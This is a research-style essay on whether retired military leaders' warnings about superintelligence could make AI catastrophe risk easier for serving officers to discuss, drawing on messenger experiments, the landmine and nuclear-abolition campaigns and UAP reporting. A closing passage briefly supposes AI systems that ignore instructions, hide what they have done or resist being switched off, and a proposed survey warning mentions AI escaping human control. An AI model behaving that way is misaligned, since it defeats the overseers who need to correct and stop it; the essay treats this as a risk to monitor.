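Some evidence for this comes from climate politics. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) describe an experiment by Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman in which Republicans were more likely to support a climate proposal if Republican leaders had endorsed it. A key reason was that the endorsement made them think other Republicans supported it too.

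If officers' beliefs about their colleagues are what matters, warnings must be public. An officer would learn nothing about what colleagues had heard from a private letter from Mullen, but might from a television interview. A public warning should raise officers' estimates of how many colleagues are worried, even if they are no more worried themselves. More signatories should also help. The tenth retired general to sign would still be useful, whereas that signature would be worth much less than the first as a costly signal.

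However, a colonel's prospects depend on superiors who are still serving and may be only a few years older, and the views of someone who left in 2011 are weak evidence of what those superiors think. Because only one retired admiral is known to have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the list of signatories could even suggest that the rest of the senior ranks disagree.

### Somebody to quote

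Mullen's signature also makes it safer for an officer to raise the subject. A briefer can mention it without saying whether Mullen is right, and a colleague who thinks the idea ridiculous is disagreeing with a retired admiral rather than with the briefer.

If retired officers give serving ones cover to discuss AI risk, citations of them should appear on slides and in the footnotes of war college papers before serving officers' private opinions change. Serving officers also need something specific to quote, so Jack Shanahan's published arguments about nuclear command would be more useful here than Mullen's signature alone.

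Most staff officers writing about whether developers can control advanced AI would rather cite Yoshua Bengio than an admiral. A retired leader is more useful for arguing that the subject belongs in a military briefing in the first place. Neither an admiral nor a professor can do much to persuade a superior who shares Emil Michael's view of the "doom loop".

### When does an endorsement change the decision?

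A simple example with invented numbers shows when a retired leader could make a difference. Suppose an officer puts the value of raising AI catastrophe at work at 2, and the cost of damage to their career at 10 on the same scale. The officer will speak if the value exceeds the chance of damage multiplied by its cost:

2 > chance of damage × 10

If the chance that colleagues will scoff is 0.3, the expected loss from speaking is 3 and the serving officer keeps quiet. If a retired four-star officer then gives a public warning, and the serving officer decides that the chance has fallen to 0.15, the expected loss is 1.5 and the serving officer speaks, even though their opinion of AI hasn't changed.

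Halving the chance would change the decision only for officers who start between 0.2 and 0.4. An officer who started at 0.5 would still face an expected loss of 2.5 and stay silent, and one who started at 0.1 would have been willing to speak anyway. A survey of the whole officer corps could therefore find a small average effect even if the warning mattered a great deal to some officers.

Suppose instead that only the current commander's attitude determines the chance of damage. If the commander thinks talk of extinction is foolish, the chance stays at 0.3 whoever signs an open letter. In an intermediate case, the commander accounts for 0.2 of the chance and colleagues for the other 0.1. Even if a retired leader won over every colleague, the officer would still face an expected loss of 2. That only equals the value of speaking, so the officer has no reason to take the risk.

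An academic could change the decision by raising the value of speaking. If a professor's evidence convinced the officer that the danger was real, that value might rise from 2 to 4, and the officer would speak even if the chance of damage stayed at 0.3. Trust in a fellow officer and costly signals would also mostly raise the value, by making the warning more convincing, but a professor can compete with an admiral at that. The admiral has a clearer advantage in lowering the chance of damage, by giving the officer cover and changing the officer's beliefs about colleagues.

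### Elections and the use of force

Most of the evidence on military messengers comes from survey experiments on the American public, in which researchers randomly give people different information and compare their answers. Golby and colleagues ran one during the 2012 presidential campaign with a nationally representative sample of 2,517 registered voters. They asked three groups how they would vote, after telling one group that most members of the military and veterans supported Barack Obama and another that most supported Mitt Romney. The third group received neither message.

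The endorsements had no clear effect overall. Obama had 45% support in the group that heard nothing about the military, and 48% both in the group told that the military supported him and in the group told that it supported Romney. Romney's share was 40% or 41% in every group. Among independents, hearing that the military supported Obama raised his share from 32% to 41%. The gain fell to 4 points, which could easily be chance, when the researchers included independents who leaned towards a candidate.

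Golby and colleagues suggest that Obama may have gained more than Romney because people expect veterans to favour Republicans, so the news surprised them. This would fit the idea of a costly signal, but the result is weak evidence for it because it depends on how one defines an independent. The prompts also never mentioned retired officers. They described the military as a whole because the researchers thought an endorsement works mainly by suggesting broad military support.

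Military opinion had a clearer effect when the question was whether to go to war. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) drew on nearly 12,000 interviews. People became more opposed to an intervention when they heard that senior military leaders opposed it, and somewhat more supportive, though by a smaller amount, when they heard that the leaders supported it. In a 2012 survey of 5,500 adults by the same researchers, military opposition reduced support for using force by 7 percentage points and military approval increased it by 3, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013). The survey covered both real and hypothetical interventions, and some respondents heard nothing about the military's view, according to Brookings' *Which military opinions to listen to*.

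That difference is mildly encouraging for retired leaders who warn about AI, since a warning is more like opposition than approval. The 2018 article also attributes most of the effect to whether a mission seemed legitimate, and less to whether people expected it to succeed. Making a subject respectable also depends on what seems legitimate, so military messengers may be better suited to that than to changing people's forecasts.

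These military leaders, though, were commenting on a decision at the centre of their expertise, and superintelligence is far from that expertise. The results also don't separate retired officers from serving ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should military veterans endorse presidential candidates?* reported from the election study that very few American voters make that distinction. Serving officers certainly make it, so a retiree may influence them less than the public's answers suggest.

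### Generals and scientists on climate change

Climate change is a closer parallel, because it is a scientific subject that has come to concern the military, and researchers have tested both soldiers and scientists as messengers. Bolsen and colleagues recruited 1,850 people online in July 2018 and showed each of them an appeal to cut greenhouse gas emissions. One version emphasised national security, including migration and possible war over land or water, and the other emphasised coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. The appeal was attributed to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or unspecified "groups". Fewer than 200 people read each of the ten combinations.

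The versions were otherwise worded the same, so any difference between their readers should be due to the messenger or to chance. The table shows how much each source changed people's belief that climate change threatens national security, compared with the same appeal from unspecified groups. The scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Source | Republicans, security appeal | Republicans, environmental appeal | Democrats, security appeal | Democrats, environmental appeal |
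|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military leaders | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| Climate scientists | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Republican leaders | +0.22 | +0.18 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Democratic leaders | +0.19 | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.19 |

Military leaders increased readers' concern about security in every column, most clearly among Republicans who read the security appeal and Democrats who read the environmental one. Climate scientists had no clear effect in any column. This is probably the best evidence that a military messenger can succeed where an academic fails.

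The evidence from Bolsen and colleagues that military leaders persuade better than scientists is weaker than it looks, because they compared each source with groups given no specified source and did not compare military leaders with scientists directly. Among Republicans who read the security appeal, military leaders beat scientists by 0.35 points, only about one and a half times the standard error of either estimate, so the gap could be chance. They also measured seven different beliefs for every combination of source and appeal, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by luck.

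The military's influence was also narrow. In the full sample, attributing the security appeal to military leaders did not increase support for renewable energy laws or belief that climate change is happening. Among Republicans, attributing the environmental appeal to military leaders slightly increased the belief that human-caused climate change is a hoax. That result is statistically weak, but it suggests that generals may lose a sceptical audience if they speak on subjects too far from defence. Attributing the security appeal to scientists reduced both support for the laws and belief that climate change is happening. Officers might react similarly to an AI professor who lectured them about war.

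Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change?*, used an ordinary soldier as the messenger. In May 2019 they gave about 1,700 American adults a short piece to read. Some read an opinion piece by a climate scientist in Scientific American, and others read one by a soldier with ten years in the army in The Military Times. Both authors' pieces came in two versions, one about national security and one about the environment. A control group read about the history of baseball.

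The soldier's piece on national security had a large effect on the most conservative readers. The researchers estimate that 38% of them believed humans cause climate change, compared with 16% of equally conservative people who had read about baseball. They also estimate that 31% of the first group and 19% of the second were seriously concerned about rising temperatures, though this difference is less certain. None of the pieces changed conservatives' support for climate policies.

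Some of the gain from 16% to 38% must be due to the argument, since the control group read nothing about climate change. The publication changed along with the author, so conservatives may have been reacting to The Military Times as much as to the soldier. Motta and colleagues surveyed people immediately after they finished reading, and warn that the effect could fade within days.

In a separate survey of service members, nearly two-thirds expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three-quarters expected it to damage American bases. A soldier who warned about the climate was therefore expressing a common view in the armed forces. No comparable survey exists for AI catastrophe, so a retired leader who warns about it cannot honestly claim to speak for serving personnel.

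### Would the same happen with AI?

The climate experiments may overstate how much a military messenger would help on AI. Climate change divides Americans by party, and the soldier in Motta and colleagues' experiment helped mainly by reaching conservatives who distrust the usual messengers. AI is less partisan. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national panel of American adults and found that political ideology predicts opinions of AI science much less well than it predicts opinions of climate science.

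Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that almost any expert can shift public opinion on some foreign policy issues, while on others people respond only to messages from a political party. If almost any expert can still shift opinion on AI catastrophe, a professor's warning might work nearly as well as an admiral's.

Walter and colleagues found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, which suggests that an AI professor starts at a disadvantage. But the main reason was a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, and a professor who warns about AI is saying much the same thing. People may exempt such a professor from their distrust of the field, or they may think AI scientists should have considered the consequences sooner.

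The few experiments on messages about AI catastrophe do not settle how much the speaker matters. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes tests of news items, including a video of Elon Musk and a report on Stephen Hawking's warning. Each item made a different argument, so any difference in their effects could be due to the speaker or the argument.

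For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that avoided the subject. Russell's passage summarised fears about controlling AI, Joy's concentrated on other technologies and Aschenbrenner's told a vivid story about the near future. Because the passages differed in content as well as author, if the experts found Russell more persuasive, it might be because of his reputation or because he had the best argument.

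*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in China in April 2026 that varied the source more systematically. The 635 adult participants received information about AI risks from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI, but none received it from a military source.

Two other studies suggest that the listener and the subject can matter as much as the speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them.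 Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

These volunteers already had high estimates, so the numbers are weak evidence about officers in general. But if familiarity works the same way in the armed forces, a retired leader would have the most influence on infantry and logistics officers who have never thought about superintelligence, and the least on the AI specialists their colleagues would consult about it.

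People may be hard to persuade about catastrophic AI risk, whoever the speaker is. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. An admiral who warns about extinction might therefore persuade fewer officers than a professor who warns about something closer to their daily work, such as an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop.

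### Experiments on officers themselves

None of these studies was designed to test officers, whose professional incentives differ from the public's. The closest experiment is Lushenko's 2023 study at two US war colleges, in which each officer judged nine imaginary AI systems.

Precision was the biggest technical influence on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Using AI to collect intelligence rather than carry out strikes raised trust by about 0.07. Lushenko did not vary who recommended or criticised the system, so he did not test whether a general's opinion would have mattered more than a professor's. He notes in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* that earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI was more descriptive than experimental.

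Retired leaders might also reach officers indirectly, through the public. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asks whether public opinion affects the advice unelected officials give on the use of force. If officers pay attention to public opinion, a retired general who persuades voters that AI is dangerous could make the subject easier to raise inside the Pentagon.

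### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign serving officers to four equal groups and show them all the same warning. It might read, "Within ten years, AI systems could escape human control and kill millions of people, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this." One group would read that the warning came from a retired four-star officer, another that it came from a professor of AI, and a third that it came from the head of an AI company. The fourth would see no source. The researchers would then ask every officer whether they would raise the subject at work.

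The professor's version tests how much technical expertise matters. The company head has expertise too, but also a commercial interest, which officers could take as a reason to believe a warning against the company's own product or as a reason to suspect hype. The unsigned version tests how persuasive the argument is by itself. A fifth group could read something unrelated, like the baseball article in the climate study, so researchers could measure the effect of the warning as well as the effect of its author.

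Researchers could ask separately whether an officer would raise AI risk in a seminar, a written paper or a briefing to a superior, since "raise it at work" is too vague for a questionnaire and an officer might be comfortable with only one of these. They should also ask how likely the officer thinks the catastrophe is, how many classmates probably take it seriously, and how the officer's current superior would react. If the retired officer's name makes officers trust the warning more, their belief in the danger should rise. If it changes what they expect of colleagues, their estimate for classmates should rise even if their own belief does not. If it only gives officers someone to cite if criticized, they might become readier to mention the subject in a briefing while their other answers stay the same.

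Testing the costly-signal explanation would take one more comparison. Some officers could read that the retired leader had spent years urging the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and others that the leader had long campaigned against military technology. If the warning had a larger effect on the first group, that would suggest that officers respond to a warning that is out of character.

Varying the commander would be just as useful. Half the officers could be asked to imagine a commander who welcomes discussion of unlikely dangers, and the other half one who has called such fears foolish. If the retired officer's name helped only under the welcoming commander, then whether officers heed a warning would depend almost entirely on their commander.

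Officers who say they would speak up may not do so, so the researchers should also observe behaviour. They could invite officers to sign up for a discussion of AI catastrophe, half on a list that classmates and instructors can see and half on a private one. If stigma is a problem, fewer should sign the visible list, and the retired officer's name should narrow the gap more than the professor's.

The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough officers. Suppose 30% of officers would raise the subject after the professor's warning and 40% after the retired officer's. Researchers would need roughly 350 officers in each group, or 1,400 for the four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. A war college class has a few hundred students, so researchers would have to recruit from several colleges or over several years. Asking each officer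 to judge many scenarios, as Lushenko did, would reduce the number needed, but officers who saw the same warning under several names would soon guess the study's purpose.

Attributing the warning to a real person is also difficult. Whatever else officers know about Mullen or Hinton could affect their response, and it would be dishonest to attribute a sentence to someone who never said it. Asking officers to imagine that the warning came from an unnamed retired general or professor avoids both problems, but also removes any influence a famous name has.

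The researchers would also need official permission, and officers who doubted that their answers were anonymous might give the answers they thought their superiors wanted. Permission could also affect the result, because an officer who receives a questionnaire about AI catastrophe from a war college may conclude that the subject is acceptable there, no matter whose name is on the warning.

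## Have retired officers made other subjects easier to raise?

Without an experiment on serving officers, the best evidence comes from earlier occasions when retired officers broke with the official view. In 1996 a group of American commanders called for a ban on antipersonnel landmines, and later that year a former head of the US nuclear forces called for abolishing nuclear weapons. From 2017, former Pentagon officials said publicly that military pilots kept encountering objects nobody could identify. The commanders got a lot of attention in 1996, but the serving chiefs kept the weapons they wanted. Pilots did become more willing to report strange objects, but few of the people who first spoke up for them had held high rank, and a new reporting procedure probably helped at least as much.

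### The landmine letter

On 3 April 1996 the New York Times carried a full-page letter asking President Bill Clinton to seek "a total and permanent international ban" on antipersonnel mines. Fourteen retired generals and one retired admiral signed it, according to The Independent's *Schwartzkopf calls for ban on mines* (1996). They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A campaign group, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, drafted the letter and paid for the page.

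The signatories wrote that a ban would be "not only humane, but also militarily responsible", because American forces had enough other weapons to do without these mines. Their proposed ban excluded antitank mines and the Claymore, which a soldier normally sets off by command. They also argued that it would not lead to bans on other weapons, because mines are unusual in killing farmers and children long after a war ends.

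Many of these officers had seen mines harm the side that laid them. Human Rights Watch's *In Its Own Words* (1997) cites an army estimate that 90% of the mines and booby traps used against American troops in Vietnam were American-made or contained American parts. Such devices caused a third of all US casualties there. Alfred Gray, a retired commandant of the Marine Corps, told a symposium in 1993 that "we kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else". Retired leaders who speak about superintelligence have no comparable experience of it.

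Officers had openly criticised mines before the letter. As early as 1954 a Marine captain, Richard Smith, wrote in the Marine Corps Gazette that the people who know mines best "hate them with a passion". *Influence and Outcome*, a master's thesis that Chester (1999) wrote while the army was paying for his studies, shows that the Pentagon was arguing about a ban several weeks before the letter. General John Shalikashvili, the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had ordered a review of the military's opposition. A senior official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate" all antipersonnel mines, while the heads of the army and the Marine Corps fought to keep some. Newspapers had reported all of this by 18 March.

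The letter was more useful to politicians. Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the campaign in Congress, complained that people had seen it as "some kind of a crusade of civilians against the military", according to the Congressional Record (1996). He could now answer by naming Schwarzkopf. Chester thinks the signatures also gave some protection to Clinton, who had not served in the military and was about to run for re-election against Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War.

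The letter helped critics inside the Pentagon much less. Timothy Connolly, a civilian official and former army captain, had told the New York Times in March that mines belonged in the same category as chemical weapons. On 17 April, the day Leahy praised the retired officers in the Senate, the Pentagon fired Connolly for publicly contradicting its policy and told him to leave by five o'clock. Nobody seems to have thought his view ridiculous, so a letter that made it more respectable could not have saved his job.

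Shalikashvili had to defend a policy that one of his predecessors was attacking. He told the Washington Post that he too wanted the suffering to stop, but that he also had to think of young Americans "who might lose their lives because they don't have protective mines". He said he owed that to them and their parents. The signatories also cared about these soldiers, but they would not be held accountable for the next war.

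### The Joint Chiefs got most of what they wanted

Clinton announced his policy six weeks after the letter. In Clinton (1996), *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative*, he told the armed forces to stop using "dumb" mines except in Korea and for training. These mines stay active until somebody clears or steps on them, and the forces were to destroy more than four million of them by 1999. The forces could keep using "smart" mines, which destroy themselves within days, until a worldwide ban took effect.

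Jones attended the announcement, but another signatory, Henry Emerson, refused to go. According to Chester, Shalikashvili had been telephoning the retired officers to win their support, and the calls had led some of them to expect a policy closer to their letter.

Destroying four million mines was a real change, but the Joint Chiefs had said they could accept a similar policy after a review that began before the letter. Shortly before the announcement, Jones and the foundation's head, Bobby Muller, spoke to Clinton for ten minutes at a White House dinner, where the foundation had paid $60,000 for a table. Muller reported that Clinton supported a ban but worried about causing a rupture with the military. Jones's rank may have helped get Clinton's attention, but it did not remove Clinton's fear of serving officers.

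Other retired officers then argued against a ban. Kozaryn (1997) reported in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* that 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton in July 1997, urging him to resist a bill that would have stopped new deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000. They included another former chairman, John Vessey, and six former commandants of the Marine Corps. They cited studies suggesting that losing smart mines might raise allied casualties by as much as 35%. Shalikashvili, his deputy, all the service chiefs and nine regional and functional commanders also opposed the bill. The generals' letter had more signatories than the earlier letter supporting a ban, and their average rank was higher.

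By September 1997, 89 countries had agreed on a landmine treaty in Oslo. Clinton refused to sign it because it gave the United States no transition period in Korea and did not exempt the antitank systems that American commanders relied on. He said in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1997) that the Joint Chiefs had changed their position three times to try to make signing possible. They did so under pressure from allies, Congress and the public, and after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned for a ban. It is impossible to say how much the retired officers added to that pressure.

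Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* concluded that Clinton "couldn't buck the united opposition of his Joint Chiefs". In the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, military analyst Dan Goure said the forces do not use their political influence recklessly but felt they had no choice. Clinton made Jones an adviser on finding alternatives to mines, so the former chairman helped carry out a policy that fell well short of what he had asked for.

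The United States has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Its forces have used one antipersonnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Just Security, yet the chairman's office was still calling mines "a valuable tool" in 2014. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum (Department of War, 2025) that removed geographic limits on using mines but kept the rule against those that do not destroy themselves. The serving chiefs' distinction between dumb and smart mines has therefore lasted for three decades, while the total ban that the retired officers wanted looks weaker than it did. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow.

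In April 1997 the Senate approved another treaty from the same period, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons entirely. Jones, Schwarzkopf and Vessey all supported it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC support continues to grow*. So did the serving Joint Chiefs. Jones and Schwarzkopf therefore got the result they wanted on this treaty, when the chiefs agreed with them, but not on the earlier one, when the chiefs disagreed. Two treaties cannot prove much, but they suggest that a president listens mainly to the officers currently in command.

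### Butler turns against nuclear weapons

General Lee Butler was the last head of Strategic Air Command and, until 1994, the first head of Strategic Command, which took over American nuclear forces. On 4 December 1996 he described his "long and arduous intellectual journey" away from being a staunch advocate of nuclear deterrence (Butler, 1996, *Statement by US General Butler 12/4/96*). He had already told the Washington Post that nuclear weapons were "morally indefensible".

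Butler spoke alongside Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander in Europe, and their joint text was milder than Butler's interview. *Statement By Gens. Goodpaster and Butler* (1996) proposed substantial cuts in nuclear weapons and lower alert levels while governments explored "the feasibility of their ultimate complete elimination". As a first step, it suggested a limit a third below the 3,500 warheads that the START II treaty would allow each side, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

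The next day 61 retired officers from 17 countries issued a longer statement in favour of abolition (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition*, 1996). The Christian Science Monitor counted 17 former senior Soviet officers among them. If officers are most impressed by warnings that are out of character, this one should have impressed them a great deal, because Butler had been responsible for the plans to fight a nuclear war and was now saying that much of his life's work had been a mistake.

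Supporters thought the generals had made it possible to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Officers Join Scientists in Abolition Campaign* (1997) said that a "veil of silence" had covered the question of whether to go below the level of overkill. But the federation was campaigning for abolition and had reason to exaggerate the generals' effect. General Charles Horner, who signed the 1996 statement, had already told reporters in July 1994, while he was still head of US Space Command, that he wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. In August 1996 an international commission convened by the Australian government, with Butler as a member, had also recommended eliminating them.

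The subject received more official attention afterwards. A senator opening a hearing on nuclear deterrence in February 1997 said the generals had "stirred up quite a controversy" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-159*). The Wilson Quarterly's *Scrap the Nukes?* surveyed a debate that included an article in the Army War College's journal. Officers at the college could hardly have thought abolition unmentionable if its own journal was discussing it. That does not show how many of them agreed with Butler, or whether any would have defended him to a commander.

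No officer then in charge of American nuclear forces seems to have publicly supported Butler. Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's head of policy, told the senators that Butler and Goodpaster were very distinguished officers, but argued for keeping the nuclear deterrent. Another critic objected that pursuing abolition was certain to be dangerous and that abolition might not be feasible.

A rebuttal that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed beside Butler's words called abolition both unachievable and "perilous", on the grounds that each remaining weapon matters more as arsenals shrink. A country gains little by hiding ten warheads when two others have thousands each, but ten could be enough to blackmail the world if nobody else has any. A ban on superintelligence would face the same problem with cheats.

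The government took Butler seriously but did not adopt his goal. In March 1997 Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads each. Butler cited this agreement as progress, according to Arms Control Today, and a cut of one-third from 3,500 would have fallen in that range. But Russia could not afford to keep its forces at START II levels, so both governments had reasons to go lower even without advice from retired generals. The two governments never completed the treaty meant to follow.

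In 2009 Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. By then four people much better known than Butler, including former defense secretary William Perry and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, had made a similar appeal. Butler may have made it easier for them, but twelve years and many other events came in between.

### Pilots who kept quiet

Unidentified flying objects are a much closer match for AI catastrophe than landmines or nuclear weapons, because only they had been treated as a joke. A pilot who reported one risked ridicule in the squadron and perhaps questions about fitness to fly. The government now calls them unidentified anomalous (originally "aerial") phenomena, or UAP.

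The change began in December 2017, when the New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had run a small programme to study UFO sightings. Luis Elizondo, who said he had led it, had resigned two months earlier in protest at what he saw as official neglect. The Pentagon has disputed his account of his role. Elizondo worked with Christopher Mellon, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for intelligence, to publicise navy videos and press Congress to take an interest. David Fravor, a retired navy commander, described an object he had chased off the coast of California in 2004.

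None of these men had been a flag officer, a defense secretary or the head of an intelligence agency. People of that standing spoke up later. John Brennan, a former CIA director, discussed the sightings in a podcast in December 2020, and John Ratcliffe did so in a television interview in March 2021, soon after leaving office as director of national intelligence. The navy had introduced its reporting guidelines in 2019, so Brennan and Ratcliffe cannot have prompted them.

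The guidelines told aircrews how to report an unidentified object and where to send the report. The navy said it was responding to repeated intrusions into its training ranges, which threatened safety and security. Pilots could report a possible collision hazard or Chinese drone without believing in aliens, and let others work out what the object was.

In June 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, reviewed 144 reports of unidentified aerial phenomena made since 2004. ODNI's *Preliminary Assessment* describes aviators and analysts who had been disparaged for seeing such phenomena, reporting them or trying to discuss them with colleagues. It states that the effects of stigma had lessened as senior scientists, policymakers, officers and intelligence officials discussed the subject seriously in public, but that "reputational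 risk may keep many observers silent".

That sentence is the closest thing to official support for the hopeful view of retired leaders, but it is weaker than it looks. ODNI gave no measurements of stigma before and after. Its list of senior people includes scientists and does not separate former officials from serving ones, whose words are better evidence of the navy's current attitude.

UFO reports rose quickly afterwards. ODNI's first annual account, which Congress had by then required, added 366 reports to the 144 in its original assessment, for a total of 510 by August 2022. Of the additions, 247 concerned events since March 2021, and the other 119 were older cases that had reached investigators late. Even if all of the original 144 had come from the two years before that assessment, the yearly rate would have more than doubled. Officials attributed the rise partly to reduced stigma and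 partly to a better understanding of the threat. By October 2024 the Pentagon's investigators had received more than 1,600 reports.

These figures count reports, though, and reports can increase because there are more drones and satellites to see, or because more agencies pass on what they have. Hundreds of the later reports came from civil aviation. The embarrassment hasn't gone away either. Ryan Graves, a former navy fighter pilot who hears from many pilots, told a House committee in July 2023 that perhaps 5% of pilots' sightings were reaching the government, though this was a guess.

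### Respectable, but for what?

A sceptic could say that this campaign made a poor subject respectable. ODNI could explain only one of the original 144 cases, a deflating balloon, as Sarma (2021) noted in *Office of the Director of National Intelligence Releases Preliminary Report*. ODNI attributed the lack of explanations to "limited data", in a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Detailed Analysis of the Government's Report on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena*, but many people took the other 143 cases as a sign of something extraordinary. When investigators had enough data on later cases, they mostly found balloons, drones, birds and satellites.

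Wilder claims also benefited from the new seriousness. At the hearing where Graves spoke, the former intelligence officer David Grusch testified that the government was hiding craft of non-human origin. Pentagon investigators reviewed the historical record and reported in 2024 that they had found no evidence of this. They traced many of the stories to a small group of people repeating them to one another.

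The objection is strong against anyone who treats the attention of generals and senators as evidence that a danger is real. It is weaker against the reporting guidelines. A navy that wants to know about foreign drones needs its pilots to report odd objects before anyone knows what they are, even though most will turn out to be harmless. Similarly, if officers began to talk freely about loss of control of AI, some of what they said would be silly, and their willingness to say it would not make a catastrophe any more likely.

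### Did the reporting procedure do more than the endorsements?

The navy and the air force offer a rough comparison. Pilots in both services had access to the same newspaper stories and interviews with Elizondo and Mellon. But the navy had a standard reporting procedure from 2019, while the air force only began to adopt one in November 2020. Most of the data in the 2021 assessment came from the navy, and most of the incidents dated from the previous two years, as aviators were learning about the new procedure. If public endorsements alone had been enough, air force pilots should have come forward in similar numbers.

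The difference may have other causes. The navy pilots in the best-known encounters trained in busy ranges off the Atlantic coast with newly upgraded radar, so they may have seen more. But the difference is also what one would expect from a reporting procedure. Before 2019, a pilot who mentioned a strange object was choosing to raise an odd subject. Afterwards, the pilot was following instructions, and a commander who mocked the report would have been discouraging compliance with navy guidance. A retired admiral could not have put the commander in that position.

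The endorsements may still have been necessary, because the navy had ignored such reports for years. Mellon and Elizondo helped to interest members of Congress, who asked the navy for briefings. The navy acknowledged those requests when it announced that it was drafting the guidelines. Former officials and pilots probably got Congress interested, Congress put pressure on the navy, and the navy then gave its aircrews permission to speak. If so, the former officials mattered more through their effect on politicians, as the landmine signatories did in 1996, than through any direct effect on pilots.

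### Making a subject speakable and changing policy

A subject is speakable if an officer can raise it without expecting to lose standing. A subject can become speakable without a change in policy, meaning what the institution does, as happened with nuclear abolition. An officer can also lose a job over a speakable subject by publicly taking the wrong side of it.

| Subject | What serving leaders wanted | What followed | Probable effect of retired or former officials |
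|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | To keep smart mines, and all types in Korea | An end to most use of dumb mines; no US signature on the treaty | Political cover for supporters of a ban; little clear effect on policy |
| Chemical weapons | A treaty banning them | Senate approval | Support for a position the chiefs already held |
| Nuclear abolition | To keep a nuclear deterrent | A hearing and wider debate; no move to abolition | More attention to the subject |
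| UAP | Better information about intruders | Reporting procedures, a Pentagon office and more reports | Pressure on Congress and, through it, on the navy |

Serving leaders got roughly what they wanted in every case. Former officials had the most visible success with UAP, where they asked the navy to collect information it could use and did not ask it to give anything up. The retired generals who campaigned against landmines and nuclear weapons wanted the armed forces to give up weapons that serving commanders still planned to use. A prohibition on superintelligence is closer to those demands, at least for commanders who expect more capable AI to give them an advantage, so Mullen's signature is unlikely to change policy while the serving chiefs favour moving quickly on AI.

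Only the UAP case began with clear evidence of ridicule, and only there did an official body report that the ridicule had eased. That makes it the one real precedent for how retired leaders might make AI catastrophe easier to raise, though an imperfect one, because pilots wanted to report something they had seen, whereas an officer who worries about extinction has only a forecast. Armed forces could nonetheless ask their personnel to report every case in which an AI system ignores an instruction, hides what it has done or resists being switched off. An officer could then describe an incident without having to defend a prediction about extinction. Retired leaders could usefully press Congress for such a procedure, which might help worried serving officers more than another signature on an open letter would.

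## When are retired leaders' warnings discounted?

Serving officers may discount a retired leader's warning about AI because the speaker looks partisan, earns money from the technology, knows little about it, or appears on a list beside pop stars. The Trump administration has also punished some former officials for what they said, though apparently none for warning about AI catastrophe. The Statement on Superintelligence is less partisan than many letters from retired officers, but its military signatories lack technical authority and appear beside unlikely co-signers, and those objections are harder to answer.

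### Taking sides

American officers learn that the armed forces serve whichever party wins. Many think generals and admirals keep that duty after they retire. Voters rarely distinguish retired officers from serving ones, so when a retired general endorses a candidate, the other side may trust the armed forces less. Presidents may also wonder which of their generals will later campaign against them, and might then promote officers for loyalty and keep the others out of difficult discussions.

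In 2008, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mike Mullen wrote in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly that the armed forces must stay out of politics. In 2016 John Allen, a retired Marine general, spoke for Hillary Clinton at the Democratic convention, and Michael Flynn, a retired army general, spoke for Donald Trump at the Republican one. Mullen objected that such openly partisan roles went against the profession's ethos.

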